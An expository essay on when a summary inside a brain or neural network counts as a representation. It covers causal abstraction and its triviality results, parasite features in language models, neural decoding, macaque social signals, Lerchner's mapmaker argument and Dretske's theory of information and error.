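The hypothesis that a layer carries x + y + z scored 100% at every layer, but it doesn't explain how the network computes the sum. It predicts only that swapping in enough activity from another input produces the answer to that input. A score therefore means little unless we also know how much the hypothesis specifies about the intermediate steps.

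### From causal role to content

Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that activity in a network inherits the content of a variable in the simple model if it has the corresponding causes and effects. On this functionalist view, a state's content depends on the role it plays and not on what it is made of. The interchange intervention then tests content as well as mechanism, because a successful swap is evidence that the activity has that role. But the argument only extends content from a system's inputs and outputs to the activity between them. It doesn't explain how the inputs came to be about shapes and faces.

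When the match requires a rotation, the vehicle can still be a set of points in the space of possible activity. Geiger, Harding and Icard also consider a stranger case. Their simple circuit checks whether two shapes match and whether two faces match, then compares the results. A second circuit has one variable for whether the shapes match and another for the final answer, which it computes directly from all four items and copies to the output. No variable records whether the faces match, but the two variables together determine this, so a translation exists under which the second circuit implements the first.

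Intervening on a translated variable can be complicated. To make the second circuit behave as though the shapes matched, an experimenter has to set the shape variable to 1 and replace the rule for the final answer with one that depends only on the faces. Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that the vehicle here cannot be a set of points in the space of states, so we would have to define it by the operation that puts the circuit into the representing state. When the shapes do match, the operation does not change the output, and in this sense the circuit already represents the match.

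This sense of representation is weak. The output copies the final answer, so the shape variable has no effect on it until the experimenter rewrites a rule. If a state's content depends on what the system does with it, rewriting a rule gives poor evidence about the content the state had before the change. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the translation as an implementation, but allow that we might not want to explain an agent's success by saying it represents the faces as matching.

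### What to make of a partial match

Pîslar and her co-authors ask whether a score of 70% would mean that the simple model is mostly right or that it is a misleading account of a network that works in some other way. They suggest that a network may use different methods for different inputs, so they combine several simple models, each responsible for some of the inputs. They measure the strength of a combination by the share of inputs it assigns to models with some internal structure. On a logic task with 64 possible inputs, single models could cover at most about half of the inputs with perfect accuracy. One combination covered 75% and another 88%.

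Better coverage makes the claim about content harder to defend, because each exception we add to the description removes a possible error. For example, if the description includes an exception for the one unlike pair that the network treats as alike, treating that pair as alike no longer counts as an error.

If a network matches the simple circuit exactly and the circuit solves the task, the network's intermediate activity can be wrong only when noise or an experimenter disturbs it. For that activity to be wrong in ordinary operation, the circuit must describe the network imperfectly, and there must be a reason to prefer that description anyway. The accuracy score cannot be the reason, because a description that includes the exceptions always scores higher.

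### Almost any network, almost any algorithm

The most serious objection to the method concerns the translations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the translation can be any one-to-one function, however complicated, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
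- Different inputs produce different activity in every layer, so no information about the input is lost.
- In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to accommodate the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild, and the adding network shows roughly why they are enough. Because every input produces different activity, a translation can work like a lookup table, which lists the activity for (1, 2, 3) under "partial sum 3, third number 3". After a swap changes the partial sum to 9, the translation has to turn "partial sum 9, third number 3" back into activity. It can use any pattern that makes the network output 12, and the third assumption guarantees that one exists. The network may never have added the first two numbers, since the translation can add them instead.

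Sutter, Minder and their co-authors also tested whether such translations could be learned in practice. On the comparison task, rotations matched the simple model much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, which would suggest that the variables are no longer accessible there. Non-linear translations matched it nearly perfectly in every layer. The most complex translation reached over 80% accuracy even in networks with random, untrained weights.

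Their other main experiment used language models from the Pythia family. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm has a variable for the order in which the names appear. Only the larger models learned the task, but the algorithm could be matched to models of every size, and the match was perfect when the models' weights were random. The largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000 of its training, but a sufficiently complex translation matched the algorithm to it almost perfectly from the start.

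If a system that implements an algorithm also represents what the algorithm's variables represent, then an untrained network represents the order of the names in a sentence it cannot complete, along with the variables of every other algorithm for the task. Geiger, Harding and Icard compare the result to the triviality arguments of the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, which targeted looser accounts of what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. The theorem shows that requiring the right causal structure is not enough by itself to block those arguments, though many philosophers had hoped it would be.

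### Restricting the translation

An obvious reply is to allow only simple translations, such as rotations. There is some independent reason to do this, since if a variable can be recovered from a weighted sum of activations, later parts of the system can probably recover it easily too. The Pythia results also give some support, because the accuracy of linear translations rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, while complex translations scored almost perfectly throughout. Sutter, Minder and their co-authors find this suggestive but say they cannot turn it into a formal justification. But linear translations sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so they too may have partly learned the task.

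The restriction could also exclude real variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks that store sequences of symbols non-linearly, with the direction of the activity encoding the symbol and its size encoding the symbol's position. They know of no comparable case in a pretrained large language model.

More recent work shows that linear translations can mislead too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) consider a language model that makes verbs agree with singular and plural subjects. Its activity also encodes whether the subject is a man or a woman, but this information doesn't affect the verb. Suppose g is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and n is negative for a singular verb and positive for a plural one. A sentence about one man has g = −1 and n = −1, and a sentence about one woman has g = 1 and n = −1.

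Now suppose the translation uses the variables u = g and v = n − g. For the man, u = −1 and v = 0. If we replace u with the woman's value, 1, and translate back, then n = v + u = 1, and the model produces a plural verb. This happens because the translation has added g to n, which the model never does, but it makes the model look as though it uses gender to choose between "is" and "are".

Sutter, Yao and their co-authors call such a result a parasite feature. They found the gender example in a real language model, using a translation only slightly more flexible than a rotation. They also prove that rotations can produce parasite features under stricter conditions. A model is unlikely to choose verbs by gender, but it could plausibly add two-digit numbers using a variable that records whether to carry a one. Their other example tests this hypothesis in Llama 3.1. If the model uses such a variable,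 replacing its value in 27 + 64 with its value in 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. The researchers found a two-dimensional part of the activity that passed this kind of test. Yet when they deleted it, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence against the carrying hypothesis, though it doesn't prove that the model never uses the deleted part, because networks can sometimes compensate for deletions.

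The geometry of the activity provided another check. In both parasitic cases, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the direction that changed the output. In ordinary number agreement between subjects and verbs, the two directions could line up. A successful swap is therefore necessary for a variable to be real, but not sufficient.

### Requiring the match to generalise

A translation that works like a lookup table would fail on inputs it was not fitted to. When Sutter, Minder and their co-authors fitted translations to Pythia using one set of names and tested them on another, accuracy was low. Their theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but not that it can be learned from a limited sample or that it would work on new cases. The same translations did work on new sentences that used familiar names, so how well they generalise depends on how much the test cases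 differ from those used for fitting.

Geiger, Harding and Icard make generalisation central to their reply. They keep the permissive definition of implementation, arguing that even a contrived translation gives an experimenter control over the network, but they deny that every implementation explains what the system does. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes or two faces are the same. If the child has a general method for judging sameness, it should also work on arrows that point up or down. A child who failed with arrows would, at best, represent sameness within a narrower range of things. On this view, a translation is explanatory when its variables belong to the system's own way of working, because only these are likely to handle new inputs correctly.

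This reply works better for lookup tables than for parasite features. The gender example worked on sentences kept aside for testing, and there is no obvious reason it should fail on others, since the activity will separate men from women in new sentences too. Showing that a summary is real therefore takes a simple translation, a test on unfamiliar inputs and a check that the network performs worse without the relevant activity. An untrained network is also a useful control, because a method that finds the same variable there has probably created the variable itself.

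Researchers can run all of these tests on artificial networks, whose activity they can record and change at will. They have much less access to brains. Neuroscientists more often fit a linear translation from recorded activity to the variables of a model and report how well it predicts them. Like the link between medium cholesterol and heart disease, a close fit may be accurate, but it doesn't show what would happen if someone changed the activity.

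## Finding a system that reads and uses the summary

When neuroscientists fit a translation from brain recordings to a variable of interest, they run it on their own computers. Its success shows that they can recover the variable, but not that anything in the brain does. Similarly, the plant's owners might find a pattern in old thermometer logs that predicts the next repair bill, even though no valve or operator has ever responded to that pattern in the way the operator responds to the overheating lamp. A summary inside a brain or a network must also have a reader to meet the condition of use, and evidence that the summary exists does not show that it has one.

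### What decoding shows

Much of the evidence about what brain areas represent comes from decoding, or multivariate pattern analysis. A researcher might record activity while people look at faces and houses, and treat each recording as a point in a space with one axis for each measured spot in the brain. A learning algorithm called a classifier then finds a boundary between the face points and the house points. If it sorts new recordings better than chance, the recordings must contain information about what the person saw. Many researchers also conclude that successful decoding shows what the brain represents. According to *Canonical template tracking*, a paper on imaging methods, above-chance decoding "informs us of the *content* of brain representations".

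Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, use the term "decoder's dictum" for the claim that if researchers can decode information from patterns of neural activity, that is strong evidence of what the patterns represent. They argue that the dictum is false. A classifier can use any reliable difference between recordings, so it may extract more information than the rest of the brain can. Showing that the information also predicts behaviour helps, but Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, quotes Ritchie and colleagues as saying that even this "is not enough to warrant inferences to representational content". Heemskerk agrees, and thinks researchers should ideally identify how the brain itself decodes the information.

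Language research shows how many representations the dictum would imply. *Does the brain represent words?* (2018) describes decoders that map people's brain scans, recorded as they took in sentences, to the internal states of neural networks. The networks' tasks included translating sentences and matching them to pictures, so the results could have suggested that the people were doing both at once. But the paper concludes that the method is too weak to identify either the task a person is performing or the mechanism that performs it.

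*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) gives definitions that separate the possibilities. A representation φ encodes a variable M if the mutual information I(φ; M) is above zero. M is decodable if some readout, from a specified family of readouts, recovers it from φ with less than a specified error. The system uses M if its output changes when an experimenter sets M to different values, so that

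P(output | do(M = m₁)) ≠ P(output | do(M = m₂))

for some pair of values, where "do" marks an intervention.

A signal can encode information that cannot be reliably decoded. If the plant overheats half the time and its lamp is wrong four times in ten, the lamp still carries about 0.03 bits of information, but anyone who relies on it alone will be wrong at least 40% of the time. A system may also fail to use information that can be decoded from its activity. For example, the language model's activity encodes whether a subject is a man or a woman, but the model does not use this when it chooses the verb.

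A more careful version of the dictum limits the classifier to operations that a neuron could perform. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) argues that if a weighted sum of activity reveals a variable, a neuron that receives enough of that activity could also read it out. The network that compares faces shows why this limit matters. The faces match on the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) but not on (0, 1) and (1, 0), and no weighted sum with a single threshold separates these two groups. In the hidden layer, both units are 0 when the faces match and one of them is 1 when they do not, so a reader only has to add the two values. Both layers contain the same information about whether the faces match, but a simple reader can use it only from the hidden layer.

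Even then, the result shows only that a neuron *could* read the variable. Whether a variable is readable also depends on the reader. Baker and colleagues point out that, given a complicated enough decoder, the retina could be said to represent which object a person is looking at. The rest of the person's visual system is such a decoder. A claim that a summary is available therefore has to specify which part of the system would read it and what that part can do.

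Heemskerk distinguishes between the experimenter and the cortex as receivers of brain activity, following de-Wit and colleagues, who complain that neuroscience usually treats the experimenter as the receiver when it should treat the cortex as the receiver. Some evidence suggests that the two receive different information. Grootswagers and colleagues found that an object's category can be decoded across much of the visual system, but that only some of this information is statistically related to how people categorise the object. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites this result and recommends removing or changing the information to see whether later processing changes as expected.

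### Macaques that track their own society

Scientists usually impose a coarse-graining on a system to make it easier to predict. In *Coarse-graining as a downward causation mechanism*, Flack (2017) studies systems that do their own coarse-graining, which she calls endogenous coarse-graining. In her account, components interact quickly and noisily. Each component combines many of these interactions into an estimate of some aggregate property, then tunes its behaviour to the estimate. The new behaviour affects later interactions, so the aggregate property can influence the components that produce it. Flack calls this downward causation. She argues that it isn't mysterious, because only the components cause anything, and they do so by responding to patterns they perceive.

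The aggregate property has to change slowly compared with both the interactions and the process of estimating it. If a group's hierarchy changed every day but took a week to learn, everyone's estimate would always be out of date.

Flack's main example is a well-studied macaque society. Whether a monkey wins a fight depends on its experience and allies as well as its size, so the others have to learn its strength by fighting. Each monkey combines the outcomes of its past fights with an opponent into an estimate of how uneven the contest is. When the odds against it are bad enough, it starts to give that opponent a subordination signal. It does so in peaceful moments, which makes the opponent less likely to read the signal as surrender in a particular fight. Within a pair, the signal almost always goes in one direction until the difference in strength shrinks or reverses. The signal summarises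 the pair's history of fights, and Flack suggests that the monkeys may then be able to forget the details, though she says nobody yet knows exactly how this works.

Monkeys appear to form a second summary from these signals by keeping rough track of how many they have received and from whom. This lets each monkey estimate its own power, which Flack defines as the degree of consensus in the group that it can win fights.

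| | What it summarises | How fast it changes | What it does for the monkeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fights | Nothing | Many an hour in the group, with a time scale of hours for each monkey | Show who tends to win |
| Subordination signals | A pair's past fights | Much more slowly than the fights | Predict that the receiver will tolerate the sender near resources |
| Power | The network of signals | Much more slowly than the fights | Predicts how costly social interactions will be |

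The summaries affect behaviour. Monkeys that have signalled spend more time near the receiver than they otherwise would. When a few individuals have far more power than the rest, they can break up other monkeys' fights, because nobody challenges them.

Flack distinguishes a weak and a strong form of downward causation. In the weak form, at least some components tune their behaviour to an estimate of an aggregate property, even if the estimate is poor. The strong form requires the property to predict the system's future and survive small disturbances. Nearly all components must also use estimates of it and largely agree on them, and the mutual information between the property and the components' behaviour should rise as the estimates converge. The prediction requirement resembles information closure, but other macaques act on a macaque's power, whereas nothing in the Ehrenfest gas uses the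 count of molecules.

This example also leaves room for error. Flack says that power is only loosely tied to fighting ability and is partly produced by the group's own dynamics, much as a share price is only loosely tied to a firm's value. She proposes comparing the group's version of power with the value that an observer with perfect information would calculate. Because power changes slowly, a monkey could keep it for some time after losing its strength. Whether this would be misrepresentation depends on whether power is about strength or about the group's opinion.

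The evidence Flack presents does not show that the monkeys track power itself. Researchers calculate power from the signals, and it predicts the cost of interactions, but the monkeys could be tracking something simpler that correlates with it, such as the number of signals alone. Settling this would require varying the signals so that one quantity changes and the other does not.

### Responding to the pattern and not the detail

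In *When do neural representations give rise to mental representations?*, an essay in The Transmitter, the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell makes a similar claim about the brain. He writes that the circuits that interpret a population of neurons are "causally sensitive to the meaning of those macroscale patterns", not to the details of how the neurons realise them at that moment. If he is right, the brain itself does the coarse-graining, because the downstream circuits treat many different microstates alike.

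Mitchell distinguishes representations from mere signals. In the reflex that contracts a stretched muscle, activity is just a signal, because the circuit reacts to the stretch without making information about it available to other parts of the nervous system. The retina does make information about patterns of light available, to the thalamus and then to the cortex, and he calls such patterns of activity neural representations. Only some of them become mental representations, the elements that an animal thinks with. These belong to a central system that weighs perceptions and internal states together to guide flexible behaviour. People think about objects, not the photons that reach their eyes, and a lamprey cannot think about types of object because it has too few levels of processing to categorise them. On this account, finding a reader that uses a summary shows at most that the summary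 is a neural representation. Whether it is also a mental one depends on whether it reaches the central system. Mitchell holds that an animal is conscious of only some of its mental representations at any time.

His claim about patterns suggests an experiment: change the details of the activity while keeping the pattern the same, and see whether the reader's response changes. Let x and x′ be two detailed states, g the proposed summary and r the reader's response. If the reader responds only to the summary, then

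P(r | do(x)) = P(r | do(x′)) whenever g(x) = g(x′).

The response must also differ for at least some states with different summaries, or a reader that ignores everything would pass.

Suppose a reader neuron has four inputs, each active or silent, and the proposed summary is the number of active inputs. There are six ways for exactly two inputs to be active. A neuron that fires whenever at least two inputs are active responds identically to all six, so it qualifies as reading the number. Now suppose the first input counts double and the neuron fires when the total reaches 3. It fires for the three pairs that include the first input but not for the other three, so it does not read the number of active inputs. In both cases, a researcher could decode that number perfectly from the four inputs.

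A reader can pass the test without using everything in the summary. The neuron that fires for two or more active inputs passes when the proposed summary is the full count, but it responds the same way to two, three or four active inputs. The coarsest summary that passes separates only the 11 patterns that make the neuron fire from the 5 that don't. Every reader has a summary like this, because researchers can always group the inputs by the response they produce. The test is therefore informative only if researchers specify the summary before they see the responses.

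The test is also easy to pass. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (Ma and Kanai, 2026) discusses a bimetallic strip, which bends as the temperature changes. The strip bends by the same amount whichever molecules are moving fastest, so it responds to a macrostate and not to the molecular detail. But nobody would say that it grasps the *meaning* of the temperature. Mitchell's phrase covers both sensitivity to a pattern and sensitivity to its meaning, and the experiment supports only the first.

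The experiment is hard to do in living brains because it requires controlling many neurons at once. Researchers can stimulate or silence groups of neurons, but the resulting pattern may never occur naturally, in which case the reading system's response may reveal little about how that system normally works. Mitchell presents his claim as a general description of how brains work and does not report such an experiment.

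### Two designs with an inner reader

Some theorists have tried to describe what an inner reader would look like in general. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa (2024), in *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency*, use the mathematics of statistical physics. A particle, in their sense, is anything with a boundary that separates its inside from its outside, from a molecule to a person. If η stands for what happens outside over a period of time, μ for what happens inside and b for what happens at the boundary, then

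P(η, μ | b) = P(η | b) P(μ | b).

A Markov blanket is a boundary that, once known, leaves the inside and the outside with no further information about each other. Its sensory part affects the inside, and its active part affects the outside. A particle is cognitive if its most likely internal path, given the boundary, encodes a probability distribution over what is outside. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa call this distribution a belief.

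A metacognitive particle has two levels of internal states, and the higher level encodes beliefs about the lower level's beliefs. Suppose the lower level encodes the belief that an object is 2 metres away, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. If this belief is a normal distribution, it has a mean of 2 and a precision of 100, since precision is 1 divided by the variance (0.1²). The higher level's belief is a probability distribution over that mean and precision.

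In the passive version, both levels share the particle's outer boundary, and the lower level affects the higher one only through it. The higher level has to infer the lower one from sensory evidence because it cannot inspect it directly, as when people who suddenly cannot taste coffee are surprised and begin to wonder about themselves. The active version adds a second boundary inside the first, with its own sensory and active parts. The higher level can then change the lower one as well as infer it, for instance by reducing the precision from 100 to 25, which widens the margin to 20 centimetres. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa treat precision as a stand-in for attention and call such changes mental actions.

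The two versions are not entirely separate. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa say that a passive particle cannot influence its lower-level beliefs directly, but in the equations for their example, the higher level does influence the lower one.

The active version meets the condition of use by construction, since the higher level acts on what it infers. Its inferences can also be wrong, because a probability distribution can favour a false value. But the formalism does not require the higher level to simplify anything. The inner boundary limits what gets through, and how much detail it removes depends on the particular system. The definition of belief is also permissive, requiring only that some assignment from internal paths to probability distributions exists, and the results on causal abstraction show that an unrestricted assignment can mean very little. The framework describes what a reader could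 be like, but experiments are needed to determine whether a given brain contains one.

In Semmler's account (*Systems Explaining Systems*, 2026), a simple nervous system that links a signal to an action has learned the relation between them only implicitly, because it acts in accordance with the relation without representing it. Higher systems take the activity of lower ones as input and learn those relations explicitly. They then send back condensed descriptions of what the organism is doing and what situation it is in, so that the lower systems can interpret new signals in context. For example, the lower systems process a shadow differently depending on whether the higher systems represent the situation as danger, play or home. Semmler proposes that consciousness emerges when this arrangement is deep and recursive enough.

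Like Minsky's B-brain, Semmler's higher systems observe lower ones in outline and intervene in them. The lower systems also read the higher ones' summaries, which gives each summary a clear use. Semmler describes the paper as conceptual and says it does not aim to propose new biological mechanisms. The proposal depends mostly on the distinction between implicit and explicit learning, which needs a measurable criterion before anyone can test the proposal. One possible criterion is whether the feedback stays the same when the lower system's details change but the relation that the higher system has supposedly learned does not.

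### Egan's objection: content as a gloss

The philosopher Frances Egan accepts that parts of the brain respond to one another but denies that content helps explain how. Heemskerk reconstructs her argument. A scientific explanation of a mental capacity specifies the mathematical function that a mechanism computes, the algorithm and structures that compute it, and the features of the environment that its states normally vary with. Egan thinks this is enough to explain why the system succeeds and sometimes fails. Scientists then add a gloss, for example that certain cells represent faces. They could have chosen "face-like shape" or "two dots above a curved line", which vary with the activity just as well, but "face" makes it easier to see why the research matters. Egan holds that content is part of the explanation itself only if scientists use it to tell states apart and some natural relation,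 independent of anyone's purposes, determines it. She argues that it meets neither requirement.

Heemskerk accepts both requirements and offers a counterexample. Chang and Tsao (2017) studied cells in the macaque brain that respond to faces, and described each face by 25 measures of shape and 25 of appearance, such as skin texture. They found that each cell computes a dot product, multiplying each of the face's 50 values by a cell-specific weight and adding up the results. This is a coarse-graining, because a face can change in 49 independent directions without altering the total. Some cells respond mainly to shape and others mainly to appearance. Heemskerk argues that because both types compute the same function, Chang and Tsao must be telling them apart by content.

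Heemskerk restricts content to what later brain areas can decode, to rule out arbitrary choices. Information that only the experimenter can extract could change without affecting the animal, but a change in information that the animal's brain decodes would either disrupt face recognition or force the brain to recognize faces another way. Heemskerk acknowledges that Chang and Tsao mainly showed what researchers can decode. They reconstructed faces accurately from about 200 cells and inferred that the brain probably uses the same efficient method.

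This reply answers part of Egan's argument. If a particular reader in the brain can recover only some of the information in a group of cells, that limit does not depend on what scientists find convenient to write. The reply is weaker on whether content explains anything. Egan could say that cells with different weights compute different functions. Heemskerk responds that the weights make sense only in relation to the facial features each cell responds to, but Egan's explanation already includes facts about which features the cells vary with. The same reader may also be able to decode "face" and "two dots above a curved line" equally well, in which case identifying the reader does not determine which of them is the content.

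### Lerchner's objection: computation needs a mapmaker

Alexander Lerchner's objection goes further, because it concerns the grouping of states as well as their content. Lerchner is a researcher at Google DeepMind but does not present his findings as his employer's view, according to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026). On the standard definition, a physical system carries out a computation if some mapping f links their states, so that whenever physics takes the system from state p to state p′ and the algorithm goes from A to A′, f(p) = A and f(p′) = A′. In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner (2026) asks where f comes from.

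Lerchner distinguishes discretisation from alphabetisation, which people tend to conflate. Discretisation is physical, as when a circuit settles at a stable voltage such as 5 volts. Alphabetisation is treating a range of physical states as one symbol from a finite set, such as "1". Lerchner argues that physics provides only discretisation. To assign symbols, an agent must already have concepts for them to stand for, which it forms by extracting what is common to many experiences. He calls this agent the mapmaker, and concludes that computation presupposes experience and so cannot produce it.

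In one of Lerchner's examples, a device steps through a fixed sequence of voltages. The sequence could stand for a melody, the same melody backwards or a stream of share prices, depending on the key someone applies. With more or fewer symbols in the set, it could even be noise. Nothing in the voltages favours one reading over another. Lerchner applies the same reasoning to neural networks, and says that anyone who identifies a physical state as a "readout" or a "hidden state" has already alphabetised it. If he is right, one artificial network reads a summary of another only under a description that people have imposed.

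Ma and Kanai reply that Lerchner conflates different kinds of choice. They agree that labels depend on an observer, so a theory that based consciousness on labels would fail. But whether two physical states have the same effect in a mechanism is a fact about the mechanism, and a scientist can be wrong about it. Renaming a voltage from "0" to "1" changes no prediction about the circuit, but an experiment could refute the claim that two voltages have the same effect.

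Lerchner gives the example of a voltage that rises from 2.0 to 2.1. He says the change is a real physical event but has no place in the computation, because the mapmaker has declared the two voltages equivalent. But if the next transistor switches on at 1.5 volts, it is on at both voltages, whether or not anyone has declared them equivalent. An engineer chose the threshold, but the finished transistor does not need the engineer to apply it. A similar reply applies to the reading of the voltages as noise. Unlike the other readings, it changes how finely the voltages are divided, and a connected device would respond to some divisions and not to others.

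A system can group its own states without a separate reader. In Ma and Kanai's example, a Hopfield network returns to the same stored pattern after a small disturbance but moves to another after a large enough one. Renaming the neurons does not change which starting states lead to which pattern.

These replies answer the claim that grouping always needs an outside interpreter, with one qualification. A reader's detailed activity is never exactly the same twice, so saying that it responds in the same way to two states already groups the reader's own states. One can group those by their effects on a further reader, and so on, but at some point a scientist has to decide where the system ends, which variables describe it and which interventions count. Ma and Kanai concede that a scientist, rather than the system, has to make these choices, but they claim that evidence constrains the choices in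 a way that it does not constrain labels. A defender of Lerchner could answer that choosing the admissible interventions amounts to choosing an alphabet. Ma and Kanai respond that a bad choice leads to false predictions and a new label never does. That seems right, though several different choices might all predict well.

Other replies do not refute Lerchner's claim that an organism makes its map without computing. *Computation Enables Action*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the mapmaker must be part of the brain, and that other software could therefore do whatever it does. Lerchner already holds that the mapmaker is physical, but he identifies it with the whole living organism and explicitly rejects the idea of an inner decoder. Locating the mapmaker in the brain does not show that it makes its map by computing.

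But Lerchner's description of the organism weakens his case. He writes that its metabolic constraints filter a continuous environment into discrete states, with no ghost inside to read them. If a living body can group states through its own physical organisation, grouping does not require an outside interpreter. His argument against artificial readers must then rest on the premise that a grouping counts as a concept only if experience underlies it. Lerchner says that a cluster found by a learning algorithm is only a compressed address, because the algorithm has never experienced red. The post quotes Alex Bogdan's objection that this "risks deciding the issue by definition". Bogdan's objection is stronger than the post's own, since anyone who thinks that experience arises from computation would reject the premise.

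Lerchner's side has a better point about correctness. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues that tying computation to a physical mechanism does not give its states any significance of their own, or any standard by which they could be right or wrong. The transistor groups 2.0 and 2.1 volts together without an interpreter, but nothing about the transistor makes this grouping correct or mistaken. The same is true of a reader neuron that fires when two or more of its inputs are active. Its responses determine which states it groups together, but they don't determine what its firing could be wrong about.

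## Settling what the summary is about

Suppose part of a visual system is usually active when an edge is in view and inactive otherwise. A reader records this activity as "on" or "off", and other parts of the system act on the record. An "on" record might mean that the visual area is active, that there is an edge in the world, or both. Anyone who agrees with Egan that content is only a gloss, or with Lerchner that it requires a mapmaker, will doubt that the system itself can determine what the record means. Other philosophers think facts about the system do determine this, but they disagree about which facts.

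### An edge, some activity and a record

The choice determines which records count as errors. Suppose that an edge is in view half the time, that the activity matches the edge 80% of the time, and that the record matches the activity 90% of the time. The two kinds of error are independent, and each is equally common in both directions. The record then matches the edge with probability

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

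The second term covers the occasions when two errors cancel out.

| Activity matches edge | Record matches activity | Share of cases | Record, if about the activity | Record, if about the edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 72% | Right | Right |
| No | Yes | 18% | Right | Wrong |
| Yes | No | 8% | Wrong | Wrong |
| No | No | 2% | Wrong | Right |

The record is wrong 10% of the time if it is about the activity and 26% of the time if it is about the edge. In one case in five, we can't say whether the record is right until we know which of the two it is about.

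If the record were about whatever it matches more often, it would be about the activity in this example, but this rule would give the same answer almost regardless of the numbers. When the record depends on the edge only through the activity, the errors are independent, and the reader is right more often than not, the record can never match the edge more often than it matches the activity. By the same reasoning, the activity would be about signals from the eye and not about the edge. If we applied the rule at every step, hardly any brain state would be about the outside world.

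In other systems the rule gives no answer. Suppose the activity is right 80% of the time, and the reader copies it perfectly when it is right and uses touch to correct half of its errors. The record then matches both the edge and the activity 90% of the time.

A state can also be reliable without being correct. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, points out that there may be no colours in the world, in which case our colour experiences are reliable but wrong. She argues that theories that explain content by what a state tracks have trouble allowing for this.

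### Dretske and the discarding of detail

The philosopher Fred Dretske made the best-known attempt to connect content with the loss of detail. In *Sensation and Perception*, an extract from his book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske (1981) gives "analogue" and "digital" an unusual meaning. A signal carries the information that s is F in digital form if it carries no more specific information about s than that, and in analogue form if it does. The sentence "The cup has coffee in it" carries its information digitally, while a photograph of the cup carries the same information in analogue form because it also shows roughly how much coffee there is and how dark it is.

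His main example is a device for teaching people when to change gear. A speedometer registers a car's speed in whole miles per hour from 0 to 99, and a converter turns the reading into one of four tones, the third of which sounds from 25 to 49. If all the speeds are equally likely, an exact reading carries log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. The third tone narrows 100 speeds to 25, so it carries log₂(100/25) = 2 bits. The tones are a coarse-graining of the speedometer's states. The converter classifies speeds by discarding information, so 32 and 43 miles per hour produce the same tone.

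Dretske holds that a system doesn't recognise or judge anything until it discards information in this way. He doesn't think discarding is enough, though, and denies that the gear device knows anything, because it cannot learn to respond to a different range of speeds. A child who has seen many daffodils, by contrast, can learn to pick them out as daffodils. Her eyes were already supplying the necessary information, and she learns to extract it.

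This theory gives little support to the idea that the content of *experience* comes from coarse-graining, because it places experience before the conversion and belief after it, when the system has discarded most of the detail. Someone who glances at a playground may see all 27 children but believe only that there were more than a dozen. Dretske cites experiments by George Sperling in which people saw nine or more letters for 50 milliseconds and could name only three or four. A marker that appeared 150 milliseconds after the letters disappeared determined which ones they could name, so information about the others must still have been available.

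The definition of digital form also leaves open the choice between the edge and the activity, because it requires us to specify s first. If s is the car, the third tone carries the information that its speed is between 25 and 49. If s is the speedometer, the tone carries the information that its pointer is in that range. Neither piece of information is more digital than the other, and Dretske acknowledges in a note that digital information about one item can be nested in information about another. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), he says that we perceive the things our internal states represent, not those states, but the difference between analogue and digital form doesn't explain why.

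### The problem of error

Dretske's strict definition of information makes error hard to explain. A signal carries the information that s is F only if the probability of s being F, given the signal and what the receiver already knows, is 1. One of his reasons for requiring a probability of 1 is that information should survive copying, so that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. If the threshold were 0.75 in the edge example, the record would carry information about the activity (0.9), and the activity would carry information about the edge (0.8), but the record would not carry information about the edge (0.74).

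With the threshold at 1, the record in the example carries no information about either. He could reply that a theory of information has to treat some conditions as fixed, as we do when we ignore the chance that a voltmeter's spring will suddenly weaken. But *Probability and information* (1983), a commentary published with the *Précis*, objects that some errors persist whatever anyone does, and that a theory of observation has to accept them as irreducibly probabilistic. The bigger difficulty is that this definition rules out false information. No signal can carry the information that there is an edge when there isn't one, so false beliefs must get their content in some other way.

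Dretske answers with the example of a map. A patch of blue ink means there is water at a certain place even if the mapmaker made a mistake, because the job of blue ink on maps is to carry that information. Brain states acquire such jobs through learning. A child who learns to recognise birds develops a type of internal state that responds to the information that something is a bird. If an aeroplane later triggers the same type of state, the child has represented the aeroplane as a bird.

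He later described these jobs as functions. Feser (2010) explains the idea with a faulty doorbell that rings when nobody is there. The ring still means that someone has pressed the button, because the bell is for indicating that. Stich summarises how a brain could acquire such a function without a designer. Through conditioning, an internal state comes to cause a movement because the state indicates some feature F, and from then on its function is to indicate F.

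Philosophers have doubted whether learning can settle what a state represents. If a horse in poor light triggers the state that dogs usually trigger, the state could represent dogs and be wrong about the horse, or it could represent "dog or horse in poor light" and be right. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, as Landau and Keren explain. Even if only dogs were present during training, a dimly lit horse would have triggered the state then too, so the state was never sensitive to dogs alone. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argues that learning fails to secure the possibility of misrepresentation. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* adds that a system can acquire the function of responding to an indicator only if it is already organised to use one.

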